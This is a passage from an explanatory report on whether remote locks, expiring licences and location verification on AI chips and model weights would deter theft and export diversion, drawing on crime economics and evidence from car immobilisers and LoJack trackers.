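# Would Remote Disabling Deter the Theft of AI Chips and Model Weights?

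## What it means to disable a chip or a model remotely

Remote disabling means making a device stop working after it has left its owner's hands, without getting it back first. Car and phone makers have built locks into their products for years, hoping that thieves will not bother with a car that will not start or a phone that nobody can set up again. Researchers and some policymakers have proposed something similar for the chips that AI runs on and the files that make up a trained model. Engineers may be able to build such a lock, but whether it would deter theft depends on whether thieves would take fewer chips and models if they expected them to stop working.

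The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a large smuggling trade has grown up around the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to that of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to deny the smuggling. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he said in Taiwan in 2025 (quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). By December 3, 2026 he had changed his mind. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes his answer to the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Trained models can be stolen too. They are data, so an intruder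 who gets into the right computer can copy them without removing the originals.

### Chips and weights

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that companies use to train and run AI models. It can do a huge number of simple multiplications at the same time. Many AI chips descend from graphics processors, so people in the trade still call them GPUs. Buyers rarely get loose chips, because Nvidia sells them to computer companies, which assemble them with other firms' parts, as Huang told senators in PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). A thief therefore usually steals one or more whole servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, or roughly $34,000 a chip, including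 each chip's share of its server.

Model weights are the numbers in an AI model that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, stored as an ordinary file that fits on a hard drive or two. Anyone with a usable copy and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and China has embraced these "open-weight" models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Since nobody needs to steal published weights, the concern about theft is limited to models whose developers keep the weights on machines they control and sell only the use of them.

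Under that arrangement, "disabling a model" can mean either cutting off a customer or disabling a copy of the weights. A developer can cut off a customer in moments, since the customer never had the weights, only a connection to the developer's servers. But if someone copies the weights file onto other machines, the developer has no connection to the copy and can't send a command to disable it. Any check of a password or date would have to be done by a chip or program that reads the file, because the file contains only numbers.

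### Three wrongs that people call theft

The clearest wrong is stealing hardware from its owner. On August 29, 2026, a truck that had collected six pallets of Nvidia equipment as planned left Oakland, California, for Fort Worth, Texas. Investigators later lost track of it in San Bernardino County. The shipment was worth $11.4 million, according to ABC News' *$11.4M shipment of Nvidia cargo stolen in California heist* (2026). Police had announced no arrests by early November. The victim of such a theft knows the hardware is gone and would gladly disable it remotely to make it useless to the thief.

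Diversion occurs when a buyer pays for chips, often in a purchase that looks legal, and then moves them to a country or customer that export rules forbid. Erich Grunewald, who studies the governance of computing power, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. No owner reports the chips to the police, because the owner is the one diverting them. This breaches export law but is not theft in the ordinary sense, and the last buyer may be breaking no law at home, since Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China.

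Judging by the sums involved, diversion seems to be a much larger problem than cargo theft. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Overhaul, a supply-chain risk management firm, has tracked more than $150 million in cargo losses of AI equipment since it began counting. A single US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro alleges the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers. The two figures come from different kinds of record, and the second is an accusation, so their ratio means little. But a lock that stopped every truck robbery would not stop most of the smuggling that Epoch AI describes.

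Megaspeed's case shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as diversion. The company installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. In mid-November 2026, Grunewald called this generally legal, provided that neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rules are changing, and at the end of that month Nvidia said it would apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access. American officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips physically ended up in China, which would be smuggling. Megaspeed categorically denies it. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of the chips, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia gets much the same computing as one that smuggles the chip home, without moving any hardware.

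The third wrong is copying weights. The owner keeps the original, so they may not discover the theft for a long time, if ever. There is also no single stolen object to disable, because the thief can make more copies and needs only one that works.

### Three kinds of lock

An on-command lock disables an item when someone sends an order to do so. For example, someone who leaves a phone in a taxi can use another device to lock or erase it. This is usually what people mean by a "kill switch". It works only if someone notices the loss and the order reaches the item, and neither may happen when servers are stolen. In the Oakland case, the victim went to the police fifteen days after the pallets left. A server in the back of a truck also has no power, so it can't receive an order until someone plugs it in.

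A default lock keeps an item off unless the right key or account is present. A car's engine immobiliser, for example, stops the engine from starting unless it detects a coded chip in the driver's key, so it works even if nobody has noticed that the car is gone. The drawback is that the lawful user needs the key every time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a particularly strict version for AI chips, in which an outside verifier approves each computing job in advance and the chip works only with a valid signature.

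An expiring licence is a signed permission that lets a chip run for a limited time, or do a limited amount of work, before it needs a new one. It works like a prepaid electricity meter, which cuts off the supply when the customer's credit runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes to measure the credit in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. An H100 can do very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> of these a second. Thirty days of continuous work would use about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup>, so a regulator who wanted the licence to last at least a month would issue about that much credit. Someone who stole the chip after ten days of full use could run it at full speed for another twenty days before it slowed drastically or stopped. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar mechanism, a small extra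 processor on the chip that requires an ongoing signed certificate from another party.

An important difference between remote locks is what happens when no message gets through. A chip with an on-command lock keeps running, so a thief can evade the lock by keeping the chip offline. A chip with an expiring licence eventually turns off, which harms the thief but also a hospital or university whose renewal doesn't arrive. Disabling an item in the hands of its lawful user is called a false activation. The harder a lock is to evade by staying out of contact, the greater the risk of false activation.

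The key holder is whoever can trigger, renew or lift the lock. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia rejects any built-in control that could disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent. It also rejects the comparison with "find my phone", because such phone features are optional and under the user's control. That distinction is fair, but a lock controlled by the owner can only protect the owner from others, such as truck thieves. It cannot prevent diversion, where the owner is the culprit and has the keys. A lock meant to stop diversion has to be controlled by someone else, probably the manufacturer or a government, and Nvidia objects to that.

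Disabling a chip can mean slowing it down or permanently destroying it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of control mechanisms, cites a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, that cuts a chip to 1% of its computing performance when its licence lapses. An owner can recover from this if it happens by mistake. The survey also describes tamper detectors that destroy a chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it. It counts expiring licences as "remote disablement" too, so readers of this literature need to check whether each author means a command someone sends or a permission that expires.

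### Locating a chip does not stop it

People often mistake two other techniques in this debate for locks. One is attestation, in which a chip produces a report that proves its identity and the state of its software. The chip signs the report with a secret key it contains, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip sent it. James Petrie, a security specialist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the company's processors already contain the key that location checks would need.

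Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is. Satellite positioning is no good for this, because the signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. The method that Grunewald describes uses time instead. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes a time *t*, the chip can be no further away than

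*d* = *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. Suppose the server is in Kuala Lumpur. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip at most 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and a reply from there would need nearly 17 milliseconds even in theory. A fast reply therefore rules China out. A slow one proves very little, since a congested network slows replies too, and in neither case does the server learn the chip's exact address.

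A chip that fails this test keeps computing as before. The people who read the result decide how to respond, and might telephone the buyer, send an inspector or refuse the next order. Transformer states that delay-based checks require no kill switch. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that calls for location tracking, does not require one either. Nvidia opposes kill switches, but it will require cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool against smuggling, Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Some buyers may welcome being able to prove where their chips are and what they are doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of customers in countries that the United States suspects of passing chips on, who could use attestation to show that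 they are complying with their export licences.

A chip's location report becomes a lock if the chip cannot run without it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments might keep the ability to restrain AI, suggests that they require chips to "securely attest to their location in order to function". This is a default lock that opens when the chip proves its location, so everything said above about false activations and key holders applies to it.

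### What there is to go on

Nobody has tried a lock on AI chips at scale. Engineers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s, but a demonstration involves no thieves. Perhaps the nearest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions as similar to the RAND scheme. Intel used it to charge customers for turning on functions already present in their processors, and it was a way of selling features, with no bearing on whether anyone stole them. So the case for or against deterrence has to draw on other material:

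- Economic reasoning about crime can say which thieves a lock ought to put off, though not how many.
- Studies of engine immobilisers can show whether thefts fell once cars had a default lock, and whether thieves moved on to cars without one.
- Phone activation locks, which block reuse after a reset unless someone enters the owner's account details, and the laws that required remote locks on phones, can show what happens when thieves steal mainly to resell.
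- Records of remote shut-offs on other equipment can show whether orders arrive in practice, and whom they hit by mistake.
- Published chip designs can show what a lock might do and what it would take to build, but nothing about how smugglers would respond.
- Indictments, police reports and investigative journalism can show who takes AI chips and by what route, at least in the cases that came to light.

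Cars and phones are the best-studied examples. Stealing one is fairly similar to stealing a server. It is less similar to diversion, in which someone buys the chips instead of stealing them, and hardly similar at all to copying a file of weights.

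## How a lock changes what a thief can gain

Economists usually treat theft as a rational choice. *Crime and Durable Goods* (Galiani, Jaitman and Weinschelbaum, 2016) describes the basic model, which goes back to a 1968 paper by Gary Becker. A would-be thief estimates what the crime would bring in, subtracts the chance of arrest multiplied by the likely sentence, and steals if the result beats honest work. Governments can therefore reduce theft by catching more thieves, punishing them more harshly or helping people into better-paid jobs, and most research has studied these measures. A lock instead lowers the value of the stolen item. Economists have studied this approach much less, but there is some evidence that thieves respond to prices. The paper cites a study by Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin of 44 kinds of consumer goods in London between 2002 and 2012, which found that thefts of an item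 tended to rise and fall with its price.

Few thieves calculate their expected gain. The criminologist Ronald Clarke, in *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997), draws on Becker but objects that economic models leave out rewards other than money, group very different crimes together, need data that nobody has, and treat offenders as careful calculators when much crime is reckless. He assumes only that offenders want something and choose with little time and poor information. That seems right for someone who snatches a phone in the street, but server smugglers probably calculate more, since they run something like a trading company.

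Clarke's approach is to leave offenders as they are and change the places and products that tempt them. One way is to spoil an item for whoever steals it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* (2016), a manual for police analysts, calls this technique "deny benefits". Clothes shops use tags that stain a garment if a shoplifter forces them off. Some car radios will not play without a code, and studies in the United States and Australia found lower theft rates for cars that had them. In the 1980s the New York subway took clean carriages out of service as soon as someone painted on them, and cleaned them before passengers could see the graffiti. Cleaning the whole fleet took six years, but graffiti then stayed at the level of other cities.

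The manual also puts disabled phones in this group, but it lists engine immobilisers among measures that make a crime harder to commit. A phone lock doesn't stop a thief from pocketing the phone, and a chip lock would not stop one from wheeling a switched-off server onto a truck. Either lock can deter theft only if the thief thinks ahead to what happens afterwards.

### The same lock on a phone and a server

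Let *V* be the value of a working item to the thief, and *d* the chance that the lock takes effect and holds. Let *s* be the share of its value that the item keeps when locked, mostly as parts. Let *C* be all the thief's costs, including the expected punishment and the honest earnings they give up. The expected gain is then

*G* = (1 − *d*)*V* + *d* × *s* × *V* − *C*.

The first term covers cases where the lock fails and the thief has a working item, and the second covers cases where the lock works and the thief has only parts to sell. In both of the invented examples below, the lock works nine times out of ten.

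| | Phone | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Value when working (*V*) | $400 | $250,000 |
| Share of value left when locked (*s*) | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Thief's costs (*C*) | $150 | $50,000 |
| Gain if the lock fails | $250 | $200,000 |
| Gain if the lock holds | −$50 | $0 |
| Average gain (*G*), with *d* = 0.9 | −$20 | $20,000 |

On average, the phone thief loses $20 ($40 + $90 − $150) and the server thief gains $20,000 ($25,000 + $45,000 − $50,000). The phone thief loses a little money nine times out of ten, and the occasional success does not make up for it. The server thief breaks even nine times out of ten and makes $200,000 one time in ten.

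The lock removes 72% of the server's expected value and 67.5% of the phone's, but stealing the server still pays because the thief's costs are only 20% of its value, compared with 37.5% for the phone. Theft stops paying when the share of value the thief can still expect, 1 − *d*(1 − *s*), falls below costs as a share of value, *C*/*V*. The phone lock would meet that condition if it worked more than five times in six. On the server, even a perfect lock would only reduce the gain to zero, because the parts alone fetch $50,000, which equals the thief's costs. Deterring this thief with a lock that works 90% of the time would require cutting the value of the parts to about 11% of the server's price, or raising the thief's costs above $70,000.

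Stealing in bulk weakens the deterrent. A crew that takes ten such servers in one truck might have total costs of $100,000 rather than $500,000, and would then expect to make $600,000 despite the locks.

A *d* of 0.9 is also generous for an on-command lock, which works only if several steps all succeed. Suppose the owner notices the theft in time in 90% of cases, the order reaches the item in 70% of those, and the lock withstands tampering in 90% of the cases where the order arrives. Multiplying these gives a *d* of about 0.57, and the phone thief is back to an average gain of $80.

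*C* is also uncertain, because deterrence depends on the thief's own estimate of it. Offenders tell interviewers that they worry more about being caught than about the punishment, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, and many don't expect to be caught. When Martin Gill of Leicester University asked an experienced offender in prison whether he had expected to be, the man replied, "Do you think I'd have done it if I thought I'd get caught?" If $100 of the phone thief's $150 in costs represents a risk of arrest that doesn't worry them, the lock no longer deters them.

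### What thieves and their buyers know

The same goes for *d*. A lock that nobody has heard of may make a stolen phone useless, but the owner has still lost the phone. Publicity can therefore matter as much as engineering. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that American police schemes encouraging people to mark their property had limited success, but that reported burglaries halved when three small communities in Wales combined marking with heavy media coverage.

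A lock's effect on unprotected items can depend on whether thieves can tell which items have one. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) examines this for LoJack, a hidden radio tracker that helps police find stolen cars. If thieves know that some cars have trackers but can't tell which, they treat every car as equally likely to have one, which also protects owners who never bought the device. If thieves can tell, they avoid the cars with trackers and may steal more of the others.

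Hidden locks probably need to be much more common than hidden trackers to deter thieves. In Gonzalez-Navarro's model, a tracker can send the thief to prison and shut down the workshop that buys the cars, so even a small chance of stealing a car with one is frightening. A lock only deprives the thief of one item's value. Suppose half of all phones have the lock from the example and thieves can't tell which. The average gain is then $115, so any phone is still worth stealing. About 93% of phones would need the lock before the average gain fell to zero.

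For a lock to deter theft, buyers of stolen goods need to know about it too. In Gonzalez-Navarro's model, the thief sells the car to a workshop, which pays according to what it expects to earn from it. A thief who sells a server before its licence expires can show a buyer who doesn't know about the lock that the machine works, and charge full price. The buyer then takes the loss, and the thief earns less only when later buyers become suspicious and lower their offers.

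### Who wants the item and what a bypass is worth

People steal the same thing for different reasons. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing distinguishes teenagers who take cars for fun, people who want transport for an evening, gangs who strip cars for parts, and exporters. It suggests that immobilisers work well against joyriders but may do little against exporters, who have the skill to get round them. In the formula, a reseller's *V* is the black-market price. A user's *V* is what the item is worth to them, which may be far more if they can't buy it legally. A reseller can still sell the parts of a locked server, but a laboratory that wants to train a model has little use for its memory modules. The user therefore loses more than the reseller if the lock holds, but also has more reason to try to defeat it.

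Diversion differs from truck theft because the smuggler has paid for the chips. In another invented example, a smuggler buys a server for $250,000, spends $30,000 getting it across the border, including the expected cost of punishment, and sells it for $350,000, making a profit of $70,000. If a locked server is again worth a fifth of its price, a lock that holds just one time in four reduces the average profit to zero. In principle, then, smugglers are much easier to deter than truck thieves, since they have far more of their own money at stake. But even that modest *d* is hard to achieve against an owner who has plenty of time to work on the lock.

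A thief can also justify spending more to defeat the lock on a more valuable item. In the examples, the lock reduces the phone thief's average gain by $270 and the server thief's by $180,000, so each would pay at most that much for a bypass that always worked. A method, once found, may work on every item with the same lock, so a group with 1,000 servers could justify spending up to $180 million. For the same lock, *d* may therefore fall over the years as the items it protects become more valuable.

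Criminologists use the term "adaptation" for this slow learning by offenders. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of British credit card fraud, which fell sharply in the mid-1990s after banks and police tightened their procedures. It later rose as criminals turned to counterfeit cards and internet sales, where nobody inspects the card. Bicycle thieves have also found a cheap way to open a widely used lock. But offenders do not always catch up. Safecracking was once common and is now very rare, apparently because safes became too hard to break into.

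### Where deterred thieves go

A thief who gives up on a locked item may steal something else. The formula can be used to check whether a theft would gain more than zero, but a thief will also consider the best alternative. If an older phone with no lock sells for $250 and costs the same $150 to steal, the thief who would lose $20 on a new phone can make $100 on an old one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists five forms of this displacement, in which offenders change the place, time, target, method or type of crime. It advises analysts to look for the easiest change, since offenders usually move to something close to what they did before.

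Clarke and others reject the assumption, which many criminologists once held, that displacement would cancel out any gain from better security. That assumption treated crime as the product of a person's character or need for income, so that blocking one opportunity would just send the person to another. But a bank robber who finds banks too difficult can live on less money, and some thieves would never consider mugging an old lady, however well it paid. The evidence mostly supports Clarke's view. A Dutch review of 55 studies found none in which displacement fully offset the crime prevented. Such studies may miss some displacement, however. *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* quotes the criminologist Ken Pease's point that if burglars scatter into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, "even total displacement would be undetectable" in the ordinary ups and downs of crime figures.

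Protecting some items can also reduce theft of unprotected ones, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. When a University of Wisconsin library put electronic tags in its books, thefts of untagged videocassettes fell as well, presumably because thieves did not know which items were tagged.

Displacement may be a bigger problem for AI chips than for most property. The argument that thieves can make do with less applies to people who steal for income. A company or government that has decided to train a large model needs a certain amount of computing power and will keep looking for it. It might buy older chips without locks, rent chips abroad, or copy someone else's trained model. Each option could cost it more or give it less, so a lock might still slow it down, but counting only stolen chips would overstate the lock's effect.

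### Who would pay to build the lock

Galiani and colleagues ask which manufacturers would choose to build a lock into their products. In the first of their model's two periods, firms sell new goods. In the second, owners can sell their used goods, and thieves can steal some and sell them on an illegal market. Buyers can tell stolen goods from honest second-hand ones, and value a stolen item at only a fraction α of the honest price, *p*. Stealing gets harder as thieves take more. Taking *m* items out of a stock of *h* costs them *m*²*k*/*h*, where *k* measures how difficult theft is in general.

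Suppose that all the goods are alike. Thieves go on stealing until the next item would cost them as much as it sells for. The next item sells for α*p* and costs 2*mk*/*h*, so the share of goods stolen is

*m*/*h* = α*p* / 2*k*.

Theft therefore falls in proportion to α. This gradual decline is probably more realistic than the yes-or-no answer for a single thief, because some items are easier to steal than others. If a lock cut the resale value of stolen servers to 28% of its original level, as in the example above, and nothing else changed, thefts would fall by 72%, leaving only the easy ones. If the lock made stolen goods worthless, α would be zero and nobody would steal them. The economists conclude that society would gain from such a lock if it was cheap enough.

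Whether firms would install the lock depends on the market and on what thieves can see. A monopolist would install it, because customers who no longer fear theft will pay more for the product. Competing firms would also install it if thieves could recognise the protected goods and leave them alone. But if thieves steal at random, a lock does not make its buyer less likely to be robbed, so no customer will pay extra for it and no competing firm will install it, even though everyone would be better off if all firms did. In that case, the economists think government has to intervene. They add that competing firms would have little reason to invent the lock, since they could not keep the profits.

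LoJack has a similar problem. Its buyers get less than 10% of the benefit, according to *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998).

In the model, a monopolist profits from locks because its customers are the victims of theft. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, so it may likewise want to build locks that deter truck robberies. But a customer who plans to divert chips would pay less for a chip with a lock, and Nvidia has already been paid for a chip that ends up in China, so neither of them wants the lock. The government does, so it would probably have to require the lock or pay for it.

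The model also leaves out displacement, as its creators acknowledge, and it assumes an unrealistically good lock, which takes effect on every stolen item and never activates falsely against a lawful user. A real lock with the same deterrent effect would be worth less to society, and customers might pay less for it.

### Predictions to check

If this account of theft is right, the records on cars, phones and chips should show the following:

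1. Stolen items with locks sell for much less than the same items without them. The size of the discount shows how well buyers think the lock works. If thieves still get nearly the full price, the lock is not denying them much.
2. Thefts of locked items fall compared with thefts of similar unlocked items in the same place. The fall starts when thieves and their buyers learn about the lock, which may be some time after manufacturers introduce it.
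3. Locks put off amateurs and casual thieves more than organised groups who steal expensive things. Theft for parts holds up better than theft of whole items.
4. Thefts of unprotected items rise where thieves can recognise them, and do not rise where they can't.
5. People start to sell bypasses, beginning with the most valuable items, and some of the fall in theft then reverses.
6. Manufacturers add locks of their own accord when their customers are the ones who get robbed and will pay for protection. When their customers have nothing to gain from a lock, they wait for a law.

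## Evidence from engine immobilisers in cars

An engine immobiliser is designed to prevent hot-wiring, or starting a car without its key, as joyriders used to do. *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products*, published by the Australian Institute of Criminology, describes the usual design. A small transponder in the key sends a weak, coded radio signal to a receiver near the ignition lock. Until the receiver gets the correct code, the immobiliser keeps two or more electrical circuits switched off, typically those for the ignition or the fuel pump. The check happens entirely inside the car, and the driver only has to take the key away.

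Manufacturers began fitting immobilisers around 1990, mostly in expensive models, as van Ours and Vollaard (2013) explain in *The Engine Immobilizer*. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a directive that made them compulsory in all new cars from October 1998, and many manufacturers complied early. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. The United States had no such law, and twenty years after immobilisers first appeared, about a third of cars on its roads had one, compared with almost 90% in the Netherlands. Competing manufacturers seem to be slow to add locks when no law requires them.

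### A rule that worked as an experiment

A lock's effect on theft is hard to measure when owners choose whether to buy it. Those who buy extra security may live where theft is common or drive the cars thieves prefer. Cars with good locks also tend to be newer, and the risk of theft changes as a car ages. Comparing a country's total thefts before and after a lock is introduced is also unreliable, because theft changes for other reasons. Car theft in Europe rose sharply in the early 1990s, partly because of the fall of the Iron Curtain, and it might have fallen again without any new device.

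The European rule largely removed these problems, because whether a car had an immobiliser now depended on when it was built. Van Ours and Vollaard compared records of every car theft in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 with the number of cars on the road. They studied 24 models, from the small Renault Twingo to the Mercedes E-class, that were on sale both before and after the immobiliser became standard. They left out models that got the device at the same time as a major redesign, since thieves might have been reacting to the new design.

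Manufacturers also switched at different times. The immobiliser became standard on the Volkswagen Golf in 1995, the Peugeot 306 in 1996, the Toyota Corolla in 1997 and the Ford Escort in 1998. A 1996 Golf therefore had one and a 1996 Escort did not, though the two cars were the same age and stood on the same streets. The economists put all such comparisons into one equation:

ln(*theft rate*) = β × *I* + *calendar year* + *age* + *model* + *year of manufacture*.

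*I* is the share of a group of cars, such as five-year-old Golfs in 2001, that came with an immobiliser. The last four terms account for anything that made theft generally more common in a certain year, at a certain age, for a certain model or for cars built in a certain year. β is the effect of the immobiliser after accounting for these. The estimate could still be wrong if some other security feature had spread just as suddenly, but central locking and alarms spread far more gradually.

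### What happened to Dutch car theft

Van Ours and Vollaard found that cars with immobilisers had a 72% lower theft rate than comparable cars without. That gap overstates the benefit, because thieves deterred by immobilisers could steal unprotected cars instead. To separate deterrence from this displacement, they compared both groups with cars from before the change and found that theft of protected cars was 46% lower and theft of unprotected cars 26% higher. They took 46% as the net effect, which they rounded to "some 50 percent" in their summary.

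Total theft would fall by that much only once nearly every car had an immobiliser. If half the cars on the road had one and all had started with the same risk, a 46% fall for one half and a 26% rise for the other would reduce total theft by 10%. The 26% estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 50%. But some displacement seems likely, and it would matter most in the early years, when most cars still have no immobiliser. Anyone who introduced a lock on new AI chips would start in the same position, because all the older chips still in use would lack one.

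An immobiliser is invisible from outside, but Dutch number plates reveal a car's year of manufacture, and sometimes the month, so thieves could guess which cars had one. Cars built just before the change were stolen less often than slightly older ones, perhaps because thieves mistook them for protected cars. This fits the idea that displacement depends on what thieves can recognise, although the economists lacked the data to settle it.

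They found no sign that car thieves switched to motorcycles, and motorcycle thefts had been falling since at least 1995. The immobiliser's effect also lasted throughout the ten years they could observe. Some thieves stole keys instead, and professionals found a technical way round the device about a decade after it appeared, but most thieves apparently did neither.

The published article, van Ours and Vollaard (2016), *The engine immobiliser*, gives a net fall of 40%. Part of the difference from the working paper may come from how β is converted to a percentage. The working paper's figure treats β as a percentage change, which is accurate only for small changes because the equation uses logarithms. A β of −0.46 means that theft falls to e<sup>−0.46</sup>, or 63%, of its earlier level, a fall of 37%. The correct conversion would account for most of the revision to the net figure. It can't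 explain everything, because it would also reduce the 72% gap to 51%, whereas the published article puts the effect before displacement at 60% or more, according to Farrell (2025), *The great American car crime decline*. The economists presumably revised their estimates as well.

The article also states that 34 cars need an immobiliser to prevent one theft. The number follows from figures in the working paper. Before the change, thieves took about 0.5% of Dutch cars a year, and a car lasted about 14.5 years. With a 40% fall, each immobiliser prevents

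0.005 × 0.40 × 14.5 = 0.029 thefts

over the life of the car, or one theft for every 34 or so cars. At 50 euros each, that comes to 1,700 euros per theft prevented. The working paper cites estimates of what a vehicle theft costs society that range from 5,000 to 12,000 euros, so the rule was a bargain even though most of the cars would never have attracted a thief. A lock on a rarer crime would be worse value. If thieves took only one car in a thousand each year, each prevented theft would cost 8,500 euros.

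### Joyriders and professionals

The effect on professional car thieves matters more here than the average effect, because the people who steal and smuggle AI chips are not joyriders. The Dutch results by type of car give some idea of the effect on professionals because, according to police investigators, joyriders mostly took cheap cars from the street, while professionals had little interest in the cheapest models. The table gives the working paper's percentages and the same results with the logarithms properly converted.

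| Type of car | Examples | Fall as reported | Fall after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Renault Twingo, Suzuki Alto | 68% | 49% |
| Economy | Opel Corsa, Honda Civic | 75% | 53% |
| Compact | Volkswagen Golf, Ford Escort | 34% | 29% |
| Mid-size | BMW 3-series, Volkswagen Passat | 31% | 27% |
| Executive | BMW 5-series, Mercedes E-class | 16% | 15% |

The executive cars cost around 50,000 euros and had roughly four times the theft rate of city cars. They benefited least from the immobiliser, and the margin of error is wide enough that it may have had no effect. The comparison may understate the effect, because many buyers of expensive cars may already have chosen an immobiliser as an extra. Still, the evidence is weakest for the cars that most resemble servers in their appeal to professional thieves.

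Studies elsewhere separate the two kinds of thief more directly, by whether the car is recovered. Researchers count a recovered car as a temporary theft, usually for joyriding or transport, and an unrecovered one as a permanent theft, for resale or parts. Farrell, a criminologist at the University of Leeds, reports that temporary theft in Britain almost disappeared as security improved, while permanent theft did not. He also cites Rick Brown's review of 16 studies from several countries. Immobilisers appeared to reduce theft in 15 of them, and mostly reduced temporary theft more than permanent theft.

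Western Australia made immobilisers compulsory in 1999 for used cars as well as new ones, and a study found that theft fell by about 8% a year as a result. According to *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products*, the study attributed this to a fall in temporary theft rather than professional theft.

Australian figures also show that the quality of a lock matters. In 2000, among vehicles registered after 1991, thieves took 29.0 of every 10,000 with an immobiliser that met the Australian standard, 47.8 of every 10,000 with no immobiliser, and 52.8 of every 10,000 with a non-standard one. A repeat of the study with 2006 data found the same pattern, with rates of 20.5, 32.5 and 34.8. The non-standard devices probably did not attract thieves, since owners may have bought them for cars already at higher risk, but the figures show no sign that they reduced theft. A law that requires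 chip makers to add a lock, without specifying how well it must withstand attack, could lead to locks that also fail to reduce theft.

### How much of the fall in theft was due to immobilisers

Between the early 1990s and 2008, car theft fell by 85% in the Netherlands. In England and Wales, it had fallen by 86% by 2023. Researchers disagree about how much of this immobilisers caused. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a British government report, estimates that they caused 25% to 50% of the fall in stolen vehicles up to 2013.

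Farrell thinks immobilisers caused more or less all of the fall in car theft. He objects that the Dutch study left out sports and luxury cars, which thieves particularly liked and which got immobilisers early. He adds that it measured displacement when plenty of unprotected cars were still available, so the lasting effect should be larger. His own analysis of American industry data found that theft of models with immobilisers fell 80% relative to a matched group of models without them.

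He argues that theft began to fall before the laws took effect because manufacturers had already protected the riskiest cars. That may be right, but he seems to overstate how many Dutch cars had immobilisers. He says about one vehicle in five had one by 1995. In the Dutch working paper, that is roughly the share of *new* cars in 1994, so the share of all cars on the road must have been far smaller. The small effect on executive cars in the table is also evidence against the idea that a few early immobilisers on desirable cars greatly reduced theft.

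The evidence that immobilisers protect the cars fitted with them is much stronger than the evidence for how much they contributed to the national trend in car theft. The effect on each item is also the more useful measure for AI chips, because nobody has a reliable count of how many chips smugglers would have moved without a lock.

### Hidden trackers and advertised ones

Two studies of LoJack, the hidden radio tracker mentioned earlier, give more detailed evidence on displacement. LoJack does not make a car harder to start. When an owner reports a theft, the tracker is activated remotely and the police follow its signal. The studies measured its effect on theft in places where thieves had very different information.

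In the United States, nobody could tell which cars had LoJack trackers. Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied cities where the company had introduced them between 1986 and 1994. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), car theft fell by 50% in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. Other things were changing in those cities too, so LoJack was not responsible for the whole of each fall. After accounting for those changes, Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three trackers in a central city prevented one car theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed.

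This is a much higher return than the immobiliser's. Immobilisers prevented one theft per 34 cars over 14.5 years, so it takes almost 500 of them to prevent one theft a year. Part of the difference is that American city centres had far more theft to prevent. LoJack also led the police to whoever had the car. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars with the tracker, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars, and made arrests three times as often. In Los Angeles they broke up 53 workshops that stripped stolen cars for parts.

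Ford and LoJack took the opposite approach in Mexico. Ford agreed to be LoJack's only customer there and began installing trackers in certain models in 2001. The scheme eventually covered sales in four states. Ford's dealers advertised it heavily, so thieves could easily learn which models to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) compares insurers' theft records from before and after the trackers arrived.

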